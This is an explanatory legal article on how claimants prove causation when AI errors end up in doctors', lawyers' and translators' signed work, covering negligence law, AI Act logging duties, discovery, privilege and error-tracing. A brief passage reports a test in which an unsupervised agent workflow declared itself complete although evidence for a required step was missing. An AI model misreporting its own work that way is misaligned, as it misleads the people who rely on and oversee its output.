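# Proving causation when AI errors are embedded in professional work products

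## What has to be proved when a professional's work contains an AI error

Doctors, lawyers, translators and other professionals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help produce work that they sign. Sometimes the system makes a mistake, the professional does not catch it, and someone who relied on the work is harmed. That person can sue for compensation, but to win they generally have to prove causation, meaning that the harm happened because of something the defendant did wrong. This is difficult because a human decision comes between the system's output and the harm.

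In a hypothetical case, a patient comes to hospital with a sudden, severe headache, and an AI tool that screens for bleeding in the brain marks her CT scan as normal. A radiologist looks at the scan, agrees, and signs a report of no bleeding. The patient does have a bleed, which goes untreated, and she suffers permanent brain damage. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study that put a similar case, a missed bleed in a stroke patient, to more than 1,300 members of the public acting as jurors. One of the researchers explained that they wanted the sort of case a real jury might hear.

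The tool's "normal" result is an AI error, meaning any output or omission by an AI system that is false, misleading or wrong for the task. The signed report is the work product. The radiologist is the human intermediary, the professional who receives the AI output and decides what to do with it. The company that built the tool is the developer, and the hospital that put it to use is the deployer.

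To trace the brain damage all the way back to the tool, and to show that the radiologist was at fault too, the patient would have to establish five things:

1. The AI erred: the images showed a bleed and the tool marked them as normal.
2. The error entered the work: the radiologist's report repeats the tool's mistake, and does not merely contain a separate mistake that happens to match it.
3. The radiologist's carelessness let the error through.
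4. The radiologist would not have missed the bleed anyway.
5. The flawed report caused the loss: with a correct report, doctors would have treated the bleed in time to make a difference.

Few lawsuits require the patient to prove all five. Which ones she has to prove depends on whom she sues and the legal basis of her claim.

### The elements of a negligence claim

Most claims over AI errors in professional work are brought in negligence, the branch of law that deals with careless harm. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, an English claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss.

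A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a particular person or group. The radiologist owes the patient this duty whether or not software helped with the reading. Breach means falling below the standard of care, which is the conduct that courts expect of a competent member of the profession. A wrong answer is not automatically a breach, because a doctor is liable for failing to make a reasonable choice, and a reasonable choice can turn out to be wrong (Berz, 2026, *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*). Damage means actual harm, so a patient whose missed bleed heals on its own without ill effects has no claim for brain injury, even if the report was careless.

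But-for causation tests whether the harm would have happened without the breach. Since nobody observed what would have happened had the defendant met the standard of care, the claimant has to reconstruct it from evidence. American juries may hear the same idea in different words. In California, they decide whether the negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm, under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 400. Negligence* (2024), and in most cases that phrase includes the but-for test.

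Legal causation further requires that a factual cause be closely enough connected to the harm to carry liability. The UK Supreme Court's *Khan (Respondent) v Meadows (Appellant)* (2021) shows how this test can limit damages. A family doctor negligently led Ms Meadows to believe that she did not carry the gene for haemophilia. She later had a son with haemophilia and, for unrelated reasons, autism. Had she known the truth, she would have had the foetus tested and ended the pregnancy, so the doctor's mistake was a but-for cause of the costs of both conditions. The court made the doctor pay only for the haemophilia, because that was the risk the advice was about. As a cross-check, the judges asked what the loss would have been if the doctor's information had been correct, and concluded that the boy would still have had autism.

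The same check works on the scan. If the head really had been normal, the patient would have had no brain damage, so that loss passes. But suppose the hospital sends her home on the strength of the report and a car hits her on the way. She can say, truthfully, that but for the report she would have been in a hospital bed. She would probably still lose on the broken leg, since a correct "normal" result would also have put her on that road. The lead judgment in *Khan* placed but-for causation fourth in a sequence of six questions, with two more filters after it. (Lord Burrows, who agreed with the result, did not find the six steps helpful and proposed seven of his own.)

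The claimant carries the burden of proof, so the defendant does not have to disprove anything. The standard in civil cases is the balance of probabilities, or "more likely than not". The Massachusetts model jury instruction *Medical Malpractice* (2025) requires the patient to show that each element is "more likely true than not true". If the evidence is evenly balanced, the defendant wins. Californian jurors who cannot decide either way must treat the point as unproved, under the instruction reproduced in California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer's *California Civil Jury Instruction CACI 200* (2023).

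A long causal chain can fail this standard as a whole even when each link meets it. Suppose a court thinks each of the five links in the scan case is 80% likely, and suppose the links are independent. The probability that all five are true is then 0.8^5, or about 33%. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem, and courts mostly avoid it by deciding one element at a time. Real links are also rarely independent. For example, evidence that the radiologist had the images open for four seconds makes both carelessness and reliance on the tool more likely.

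### Suing the professional and suing the developer

A malpractice claim is a negligence claim against the professional, so the patient may not need to mention the AI. She can argue that the images showed a bleed, that a competent radiologist would have reported it, and that treatment would then have prevented her injury. The comparison is with what would have happened if the radiologist had read the scan carefully. That the radiologist would have missed the bleed without the tool too is therefore no defense unless a careful radiologist might also have missed it. The tool becomes part of the proof when the alleged breach concerns its use, for example that the radiologist relied on software unsuited to this kind of scan or signed the report without looking at the images properly.

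In a negligence claim against the developer, the patient must first establish that the developer owed her a duty, which is open to argument. A&O Shearman report the view that the developer of a narrow tool such as this one may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors in the output were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to detect, and that they would cause harm. The maker of a general-purpose model that someone else adapted for scans is much less likely to owe one. The patient then has to show that the developer was careless in how it built, tested or described the tool. The missed bleed alone does not establish that, since any screening tool will miss some. She also has to prove that this radiologist would probably have reported the bleed if the tool's output had been correct.

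Under product liability, a claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 treats a product as defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. The Act probably does not cover software supplied on its own. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) suggests that a chatbot used by a clinician may fall outside the Act, while radiology equipment with built-in AI might fall within it. The Act also covers only death, personal injury and damage to private property, so a client who loses money through a flawed court filing or contract translation could not use it even if software counted as a product. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, is reviewing the treatment of software. The EU's revised Product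 Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, although the EU dropped a companion proposal on fault-based claims, the AI Liability Directive.

| What the patient may have to prove | Claim against the radiologist | Claim against the developer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI erred | Only if the alleged breach concerns use of the tool | Yes, and also that carelessness (negligence) or a defect (product liability) lay behind the error |
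| The error entered the report | Only if the alleged breach concerns use of the tool | Yes |
| The radiologist was careless | Yes | No, though the developer may raise it to shift or share blame |
| The bleed would otherwise have come to light | Yes: a careful reading would probably have found it | Yes: with a correct output, this radiologist would probably have reported it |
| The flawed report caused the loss | Yes | Yes |

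The harder an AI error is for a radiologist to spot, the stronger the case that the developer owed a duty, and the weaker the case that the radiologist was careless. According to Clyde & Co, if the clinician reasonably relied on a tool that turned out to be wrong, there is no breach and the malpractice claim fails, so the patient has to turn to the companies that made or supplied the tool. In England, if the tool is standalone software, she must prove that a developer she has never dealt with was negligent. A patient treated in a National Health Service hospital may also have a claim against the hospital, because its own duty to her can make it liable for a fault in a tool it bought.

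### Why a human in the middle makes proof harder

If a faulty infusion pump delivers ten times the right dose, engineers can test the pump, and the dose explains the injury. When a radiologist using an AI tool misses a bleed, there are at least two possible explanations. The radiologist may have noticed something faint but let it go because the tool had marked the scan as normal. Or the radiologist may never have seen the bleed, in which case the tool's result changed nothing. The report would be the same in either case. If the court finds the two explanations equally likely, the claim against the developer fails, because the patient has not shown that the tool affected the report.

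Only the radiologist could know which history is true, and even the radiologist may not, because people are poor at reconstructing why they agreed with a suggestion months earlier. The radiologist will also be answering as a defendant, or as someone who could become one. "I read the images carefully and formed my own view" is good evidence against a charge of carelessness, but it also helps the developer, since it implies that the tool made no difference. The patient was not in the reading room and has little evidence to test the account against. Berz finds that medical negligence claims often fail because of this kind of imbalance in information, even without AI. Clyde & Co advise clinicians who consult chatbots to write down why they used the tool, what they asked it, how they applied the answer to the patient and why they agreed with it. Without such a note, a court has to infer the reasoning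 from whatever records the software kept.

It was also uncertain, before anyone opened the scan, whether the patient would recover. Suppose, with invented figures, that 40 in 100 patients with this kind of bleed recover well if treated promptly and 10 in 100 recover well if not. The missed diagnosis then reduced her chance of a good recovery by 30 percentage points. Yet even with a correct report she would more likely than not have done badly, so her claim for the brain damage fails the ordinary but-for test. Courts have developed some substitutes for but-for proof, within limits. Lawyers' clients face a similar difficulty, since a case lost after a flawed filing might also have been lost with a perfect one.

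A patient who alleges that a radiologist misused an AI tool has to show what proper use would have produced, and Clyde & Co warn that this may be hard to replicate. The developer may have updated the software since, and some systems give different answers to the same input.

### The UK Legal Statement and the shortage of cases

The most detailed attempt to apply English law to these problems is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published on 7 July 2026. The statement deals with unintended harm. The taskforce is a LawtechUK initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales. Six barristers, led by Matthew Lavy KC, drafted the statement in consultation with LawtechUK's expert group of academics and practitioners.

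The taskforce's statement is not law. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes the taskforce's warning that the text "is not intended to be legal advice", and Lavy told the Law Gazette that the drafters had deliberately avoided any opinion on what the law should be. Courts may still follow it. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* points out that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

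The drafters' main conclusion is that existing English law can generally cope without a special regime for AI. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot be liable, so courts will divide responsibility among the people and companies who develop, deploy and use it. The drafters think the but-for test for causation will usually work. They accept that the opacity of AI systems can make it hard to establish why something happened, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes their view that such difficulties are "neither more severe nor different in kind" than those in other fields. The final version covers causation at greater length than the consultation draft of January 2026, which suggests that readers of the draft were less sure than the drafters.

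Some caution about that confidence is reasonable. The taskforce's job includes promoting the use of English law for new technology, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026), so it has a reason to find English law adequate. Lavy acknowledged to the Law Gazette that consultees had asked about "liability gaps", including the difficulty of proving causation. He considered the gap more theoretical than real, but conceded that certainty might have to wait for decided cases. Even where the legal rule is clear, a patient may be unable to prove what a radiologist was thinking.

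Courts have decided very few cases on this question. The drafters saw no conceptual obstacle to a negligence claim over harm from a faulty AI system, but according to the Law Gazette they also noted that English courts had apparently not yet decided one. By mid-2024, no US court had squarely decided who is liable for an injury involving medical AI. The best-known claim against a developer, *Raine v OpenAI*, was still pending in California in July 2026, when *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) discussed it. The family allege that ChatGPT contributed to a young man's suicide, and OpenAI responds that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources more than a hundred times. No professional stood between him and the chatbot, so even a final judgment would not settle how a court should treat a radiologist who looked at the same scan as an AI system and agreed with it.

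## Obtaining and preserving the records of AI use

The patient in the scan case starts with only the signed report, and she may not know that software analyzed her scan. Almost everything else that could show how the AI error got into the report is stored on the hospital's or the developer's computers and is often scheduled for deletion.

### What records exist and how long they last

The most useful record is usually the interaction log, which lists prompts, outputs, model version and user actions with time stamps. For the scan, a good log would show when the tool marked the images as normal, which version did so, and when the radiologist opened the result. Few logs are that complete, so a claimant will want other records too. The retention periods below are rough, because contracts and account settings often override them.

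| Record | Who usually holds it | How long it tends to last |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The user's account, the deployer or the developer | From no time at all, under a "zero retention" contract, to several years; deleted consumer chats often disappear within about a month |
| Model version and settings | The developer, sometimes the deployer | Until the next update, unless the log captures them |
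| System prompt | Whoever configured the tool | Until someone edits it, unless old versions survive |
| Drafts and edit history | The law firm, translator or agency | Often as long as the client file, commonly six years or more; automatic saves may go sooner |
| Health record and its audit trail | The hospital | Years |
| AI scribe audio | The scribe's developer or the hospital | Often days or weeks |
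| Validation and performance reports | The developer and the hospital | Usually years |
| Training records and AI policies | The deployer | Years, though new versions may overwrite old ones |

The system prompt contains the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before the user types anything. A law firm might, for example, instruct its drafting tool to cite only cases from a particular database. If the firm changes that instruction after a flawed filing, rerunning the same question tests the new configuration, which may be of little help in explaining the original error.

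An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. If the note gives the wrong dose, the audio may be the only independent record of what the doctor said. Privacy is a good reason to delete the audio quickly, but a dispute over what the doctor said may then depend on what the patient and doctor remember.

Training records and policies matter because they show who was supposed to catch the error. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that organisations tend to offer an organisational chart when asked about human oversight. Better evidence would name the reviewer and state when that person had to step in.

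Work by AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves, requires separate proof that each step happened. In a small test of supplier onboarding, *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) found that an unsupervised workflow reported itself complete although the evidence for one required step was missing. A translation agent's statement that it checked a term against the client's glossary therefore needs a record of the check to support it.

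Many of these records can disappear long before a claim begins. In England, a patient generally has three years to sue for personal injury, either from the injury or from when she knew enough about it. A client usually has six years to sue over a negligent filing or translation. Scribe audio kept for only two weeks will be gone before most patients think of consulting a lawyer.

### The EU's logging duties

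The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a general rule on AI logs, although it covers only systems that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be technically able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Article 19 requires the developer (the Act's word is "provider") to keep those logs, and Article 26(6) requires the deployer to keep them too.

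The developer and the hospital must both keep logs for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26* set out. A hospital that deleted its scan logs after six months might have to explain why that was appropriate for a tool whose mistakes can take years to surface. But each party has to keep only the logs under its control, so if the tool runs on the developer's servers, the hospital may have none to keep.

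The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), however, bars organisations from keeping personal data for longer than they need it, and the six-month rule applies unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* treats six months as a legal baseline for retention schedules. An organisation that wants to keep logs for longer needs a reason, and the GDPR recognises defending a legal claim as one.

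Article 12 is also vague about what a log must contain. It requires logging of events relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the product after sale and monitoring its operation. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in a crowd. These include the start and end of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. An AI scan reader could arguably comply without recording whether the radiologist looked at its output before or after forming a view. The logs are mainly for regulators and the companies' own monitoring, and none of the three articles gives an injured patient a right to see them.

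None of these duties applies yet. They were originally due to start in August 2026 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses (Annex III) and in August 2027 for those covered by EU product safety law (Annex I), including medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Its preamble cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

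Even then, the duties will not apply to every tool in use. A system already on the market stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a developer that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model afterwards. Because AI tools change often, the exemption will often depend on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest, which may help patients of public hospitals.

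The Omnibus also allows the Commission to relax some duties for Annex I products, such as medical devices, where sector rules already give equal or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases. The provisions it can limit include Articles 12 and 19 but not Article 26. Those limits may still reduce the records available from a hospital, which can keep only the logs that the device was built to generate.

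### Which professional tools the EU duties reach

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a medical AI tool is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally falls into class IIa or above, which requires such an assessment. The scan reader would almost certainly count as high-risk.

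Other hospital software may not. A scribe that only turns speech into text may not be a medical device, and a device in the lowest risk class generally doesn't need an outside assessor. Under the Omnibus, software used solely for convenience or efficiency is also not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health. Developers and regulators are likely to disagree about how to classify a scribe that summarises symptoms. The rules for devices could change again, since RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* mentions continuing efforts to stop several frameworks from regulating the same device.

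For tools that are not regulated products, high-risk classification depends on whether their intended purpose appears on the Annex III list. The European Commission describes that list as exhaustive and looks to the purpose the developer has defined, including in its instructions and marketing. Adding a human reviewer does not take a listed system out of the high-risk class. The reviewer's involvement can count only as evidence that the system's own task is minor, such as preparatory work.

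Annex III's entry on the administration of justice covers systems meant to help judicial authorities, or bodies resolving disputes out of court, to research and apply the law. A tool that drafts filings for one side's lawyers is probably outside it. Annex III does not list translation as a separate use. A translation tool could be covered as part of a system for examining asylum claims, for example, but the Act's preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work that can escape the high-risk label.

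General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. According to DLA Piper (2026), organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT or Harvey, an assistant for lawyers, are automatically high-risk because someone could use them for any purpose. If the classification depends on the developer's stated purpose, a doctor does not make an office chatbot high-risk just by pasting a patient's symptoms into it. The guidelines are still a draft, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

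So the logging duties will mostly help patients. Clients of lawyers and translators will usually depend on contracts, professional rules and whatever records the software saved. Even patients may have trouble finding out that a log exists, because the Act's duty to tell people about an AI-assisted decision covers only Annex III systems, which excludes most medical devices.

### Record-keeping rules in the United States and England

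The United States has no general duty to log AI use. The nearest federal equivalent in medicine is the Security Rule under HIPAA, the health privacy law, which requires hospitals to have ways of recording and examining activity in systems that hold electronic patient data. This is why a hospital can usually find out who opened a patient's record and when. The rule does not specify which events to record, and it does not require hospitals to record what an AI tool recommended. Hospitals must keep HIPAA documentation for six years, but lawyers disagree about whether that requirement covers the raw audit logs.

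Since January 2025, separate federal transparency rules have required developers of certified health record software that supply predictive decision support to give users information, under 31 headings, about how the model was built and tested. A claimant could use this information to argue that the hospital knew the tool performed poorly on patients like her, though it would not show what happened with her own scan. In December 2025 the health department proposed to drop these "model card" requirements, so a claimant's lawyer needs to check which version of the rules applied on the date of treatment.

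In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance to widen the range of clinical decision support software that it does not actively regulate. This software consists mostly of tools whose reasoning a clinician can check independently. Software that analyses medical images is still a device by statute, so the scan reader should have an FDA file containing performance data, but a text-based tool that suggests a diagnosis might have no such file.

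State laws tend to focus on disclosure and review. Texas requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to tell the patient and to review the records it creates. California requires a disclaimer on clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them. Patients may learn through such rules that AI was involved, but the rules do not guarantee that the prompts are preserved. States can also require retention. For example, California makes employers keep data from automated decision systems for four years, under a rule written for job discrimination claims.

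England has no AI logging duty either. An English patient can use data protection law to request a copy of her personal data, including prompts and outputs that identify her, and should normally receive it within a month and free of charge. An American patient has a similar right to her medical record under HIPAA, but hospitals usually treat the audit trail as separate from that record, so she has to seek it through litigation.

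### From the preservation letter to sanctions

Because deletion is often automatic, the claimant's lawyer should begin with a preservation letter telling the hospital that a claim is likely and asking it to suspend deletion. A request to keep "the medical records" may not stop the scheduled deletion of the scribe audio and the model version, so the letter should name the tool, the date of the scan and each type of record in the table above.

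In US federal courts, a party must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably anticipates litigation. A developer that nobody has sued usually has no such duty, even if it receives a letter asking it to preserve records. The claimant can instead ask the hospital to obtain the logs under its contract with the developer, or sue the developer early enough to bind it as a party.

Once the case is under way, each side can demand documents from the other if the request is relevant and proportionate. Jan Marin, a Canadian malpractice lawyer quoted by Hendry (2025) in *Part 2*, expects these demands to cover system logs, version histories and performance data, and perhaps training datasets. Developers will resist disclosing training datasets on the grounds that they are trade secrets. A patient trying to prove that one report was wrong rarely needs them, and would find error rates on similar scans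 more useful.

A subpoena can compel a developer that is not a party to hand over records. However, the Stored Communications Act bars some communication services from disclosing message contents in response to a civil subpoena, and courts have not settled how far it covers chatbot conversations. It is usually simpler to demand the conversations from the user, who can export them from the account.

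Litigants can sometimes obtain developers' logs, however. In the copyright litigation against OpenAI in New York, the court ordered the company in 2025 to preserve chats that it would otherwise have deleted, and later to produce 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. But OpenAI was a defendant in that case, and a court would probably hesitate to put such a burden on a nonparty over one missed bleed.

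English procedure is broadly similar. A court can order disclosure from a likely defendant before a claim starts, and from someone who is not a party once the claim is under way. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, courts can also order a defendant to disclose evidence, and they presume the product is defective if the defendant does not comply.

If the evidence has already gone, the consequences in US federal courts depend on Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e). The rule applies only if four things are true:

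- the information existed in electronic form and the party had a duty to preserve it;
- it has been lost;
- the loss happened because the party failed to take reasonable steps;
- nothing can restore or replace it.

If the loss harms the other side's case, the judge can order whatever is needed to cure that harm, such as letting the jury hear about the deletion. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before imposing severe sanctions, such as telling the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable or deciding the case outright.

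If the hospital's system erased the scan log after 30 days and the patient complained on day 60, the hospital probably had no duty to preserve the log when it was erased, so she has no remedy under Rule 37(e). If she complained on day 10 and the hospital forgot to turn off the deletion, she can ask the court to order measures that cure the prejudice from the loss. But the judge will not instruct the jury to presume that the log was unfavorable to the hospital, because that requires intent to deprive her of it. If the tool never kept a log, Rule 37(e) does not apply, because no information was lost. Most malpractice claims go to state courts, and some of these are stricter. New York judges, for example, can allow an adverse inference when evidence was destroyed through negligence.

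English judges have more discretion when records are missing. A&O Shearman report the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a court may draw inferences, or treat the claimant's evidence more benevolently, where the defendant's failure to record or retain information contributed to the uncertainty. The Court of Appeal did something similar in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010), where an employer had failed to measure the noise to which it exposed a seaman who later went deaf. The principle covers records that the defendant should have made, as well as those it lost. In AI cases, however, the claimant may first have to show that the defendant should have kept a log, and outside medicine there is seldom a rule requiring one.

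### Whether chatbot conversations are privileged

Even a conversation that survives may be off limits. In US law, attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between client and lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A separate rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for litigation. (In the name of this doctrine, "work product" means preparation for a lawsuit, and has nothing to do with scan reports or certified translations.)

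The best-known ruling on chatbots comes from a criminal case, *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, learned that he was under investigation and used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence, which his lawyers had not asked him to do. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording the conversations. Judge Jed Rakoff held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection covered the documents. He believed that no US court had faced the question before.

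In Rakoff's view, attorney-client privilege failed simply because Claude is not a lawyer. Nor were the chats confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to third parties. Whether Heppner had been seeking legal advice was a closer question, but he had acted on his own initiative and Claude disclaimed giving such advice. Sending the results to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The work product argument failed because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared nor requested the documents, and because the documents did not reflect the lawyers' strategy at the time.

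Rakoff left room for a different result if the lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude. It "might arguably" then have counted as their agent, as an accountant helping a lawyer sometimes does. Cohen & Gresser's *SDNY rules that AI-generated documents are not privileged* therefore advises clearly documenting any such instruction.

Commentators differ on whether a business account would be safer. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* suggests that tools with confidentiality guarantees may be treated differently, while Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026) says the court's reasoning extends to some enterprise services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. The second reading seems closer to the opinion, because the chatbot would still not be a lawyer even if a better contract resolved the confidentiality problem.

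The ruling's work product holding is less secure in civil cases. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, also decided in February 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan protected a self-represented plaintiff's AI-assisted preparation. The federal civil rules protect material prepared for litigation "by or for another party or its representative", so a party's own preparation can qualify without a lawyer's involvement. Rakoff read the doctrine more narrowly and expressly disagreed with an earlier civil decision from his own district. A patient who uses a chatbot to organise her claim can therefore reasonably argue for protection, but cannot be sure of getting it.

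A lawyer's prompts are more likely to be protected from disclosure if they were written for a lawsuit. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), a federal judge in California treated prompts that the plaintiffs' lawyers had written to test ChatGPT as protected opinion work product, because the choice of questions revealed the lawyers' thinking.

These protections rarely cover the conversations that matter most in a claim over an AI error. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient's symptoms is not preparing for litigation, and neither is a translator who uses one to check a contract term. A lawyer who drafts a filing with AI can probably withhold the prompts from the opposing party. But if the client later sues over that filing, the lawyer cannot assert attorney-client privilege against the client, because the privilege belongs to the client.

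Conversations with a chatbot after the event are riskier for the professional. A radiologist who hears of a complaint and types "could I have missed this because the software said normal?" into a public chatbot may have created the patient's best evidence. The same question to a defence lawyer would be privileged. Many states also shield hospitals' internal peer reviews from disclosure, but this protection generally does not cover logs that a system creates in the ordinary course of care.

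### Whether logging hurts or protects careful users

Some professionals conclude that it is safer to keep as few records of AI use as possible. A log can show that a radiologist spent four seconds on a scan, or dismissed a warning that turned out to be right. Marin expects AI records to weaken a familiar defence, in which a doctor who cannot remember the patient describes a reasonable "usual practice" and asks the court to assume they followed it. Missing records can also help the professional, because the claimant bears the burden of proof and gaps in the evidence usually count against them.

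Hindsight can also be unfair to careful users. Suppose, using invented figures, that 10 out of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and an AI tool flags 9 of those along with 99 normal ones. A radiologist who dismisses 100 flags and is wrong about one has been right 99% of the time, but the jury at trial will focus on the one that was wrong. To put that dismissal in context, the defence needs the records of the other 99, which means keeping more than the records of the disputed scan, with other patients' details removed.

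The argument for logging is that it can distinguish careful users from careless ones. Marin points out that the same record can support a defence by showing a reasonable response to an alert. (Her firm, which represents injured people, partnered in producing the article.) If the log shows that the radiologist studied the images for several minutes before opening the tool's result, an accusation of rubber-stamping is hard to sustain. The log may also help shift blame to the developer by showing that the tool gave the wrong answer without any on-screen indication of uncertainty.

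On balance, the argument against logging is strongest for users who have something to hide. A log exposes a careful professional to some risk from an awkward entry read in isolation, but without one they have only their memory to offer against the claimant's expert, who will say that a careful reader would have seen the bleed. Having no records is also a less dependable advantage in England, where a court may hold the gap against whoever should have kept them. Deleting records after a complaint is worse than either keeping them or never creating them.

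The radiologist often has no say in what the software saves or for how long, because the contract between the hospital and the developer sets those terms. The radiologist can still write a short note of the kind that Clyde & Co recommend to clinicians who consult chatbots. If the note goes into the health record, the hospital will normally keep it for years, long after the software's log is gone.

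## Tracing the error in the finished work back to the AI

Once the claimant has the records, an expert can try to show that the error in the signed document came from the AI system and not the professional. The expert traces the document back to the system's output, then follows everything that happened to the text before someone signed it.

1. **Find the error.** The expert needs to identify the exact words that are wrong, what they should have been, and how anyone knows. Nobody can trace "the note is inaccurate", but an expert can trace a penicillin allergy that the patient doesn't have.
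2. **Match it to a logged output.** The log should contain an output with the same error and an earlier time stamp. Identical wording is strong evidence, especially if the wording is odd. If only the substance matches, the professional may have reached the same wrong answer alone. The expert should also read the prompt, because a user who typed in a wrong date may simply have got it back.
3. **Follow it through the drafts.** Comparing each saved version with the next shows who or what made each change. An error can disappear and return, for example when a colleague corrects a paragraph and someone later pastes the old one back in.
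4. **Record what the professional saw, changed and approved, and when.** Delivery of a draft to an inbox does not show that anyone opened it. Edits are better evidence of attention. A lawyer who fixed a comma next to a fake citation was at least looking at that sentence.

### A worked example: the allergy that the patient did not have

In this invented example, a doctor asks a patient about allergies and she answers, "no allergy to penicillin". An AI scribe drafts the note and lists a penicillin allergy. The doctor signs the note nine seconds after opening it. Three weeks later the patient goes into hospital with a serious infection. A doctor there gives her gentamicin instead of a penicillin, and she loses part of her hearing, a known side effect of gentamicin.

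| Time | Entry | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:04:10 | Audio: "no allergy to penicillin" | What the patient told the doctor | Whether she was right about her own history |
| 10:19:32 | Transcript: "no allergy to penicillin" | The software heard her correctly | Whether the next step used this transcript |
| 10:19:41 | Draft note: "Allergies: penicillin" | The error existed before the doctor opened the note | Why the software dropped the "no" |
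| 10:26:05 | The doctor's account opens the draft | The doctor could have read it | Who was at the keyboard, and whether the allergy line was on screen |
| 10:26:14 | The same account signs, with no edits | The AI's wording went into the record unchanged | Whether the doctor read the line and believed it, or never read it |
| 10:26:15 | The allergy list updates from the note | How the error spread to the rest of the record | Whether an older entry already listed the allergy |
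| Three weeks later | A hospital doctor opens the allergy list, then prescribes gentamicin | The second doctor could have seen the error before prescribing | Whether that doctor would otherwise have chosen a penicillin |

Comparing the transcript with the draft gives the strongest evidence. The error appears in the draft but not in the transcript, and no person edited the text in the nine seconds between them, so the error almost certainly arose when the software summarised the conversation. If the clinic had already deleted the audio and the transcript, the draft alone would be just as consistent with the patient having misspoken.

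The doctor signed the note nine seconds after opening it, according to the recorded times. People read about four words a second, so she could have read about 36 words of a note that might run to 300. That is good evidence that she did not read the whole note after opening it, but she may have gone straight to the allergy line, or read the draft earlier in a preview window that the log does not cover. The expert also has to check that both times come from the same clock. If the scribe recorded the opening, the hospital's system recorded the signature, and the two clocks were ten seconds apart, the real gap could have been 19 seconds.

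### Working without logs

If there is no log, the claimant has to rely on circumstantial evidence. The most recognisable sign of AI use is a source that does not exist. Lawyers who misremember a case tend to get the year or a name wrong, but rarely invent a whole judgment with a plausible citation. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the best-known American example, lawyers filed a brief that relied on made-up cases, and one of them admitted he had got them from ChatGPT.

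Without an admission, a fake source may not be enough to prove that AI was used. In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), an English barrister who had cited five non-existent cases denied using AI to find them. The court said she had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and denied it untruthfully, but it did not decide which. A fake citation is also weak evidence of which tool or version produced it, which a claimant needs to know before suing a developer. Nor does it prove that AI caused a separate mistake elsewhere in the document.

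A professional's earlier work can provide a comparison. Suppose a translator has translated a contract term the same way in 30 contracts for one client, then uses a different, wrong term in a file finished in a third of the usual time. That suggests the translator worked differently, possibly by using AI, although a subcontractor or a new glossary could also explain the change. Other people's work may be more useful. If ten clinics that use the same AI scribe all find notes where the word "no" is missing, the doctor in this case is an unlikely source of the error.

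Witnesses are more helpful on habits and circumstances than on what someone was thinking months ago. A secretary may know that the lawyer always pasted in research from a chatbot, and a billing record may show that the lawyer billed twelve minutes for a fifteen-page brief. Subscription receipts and browser history can establish that the lawyer had the chatbot open the afternoon the brief was written.

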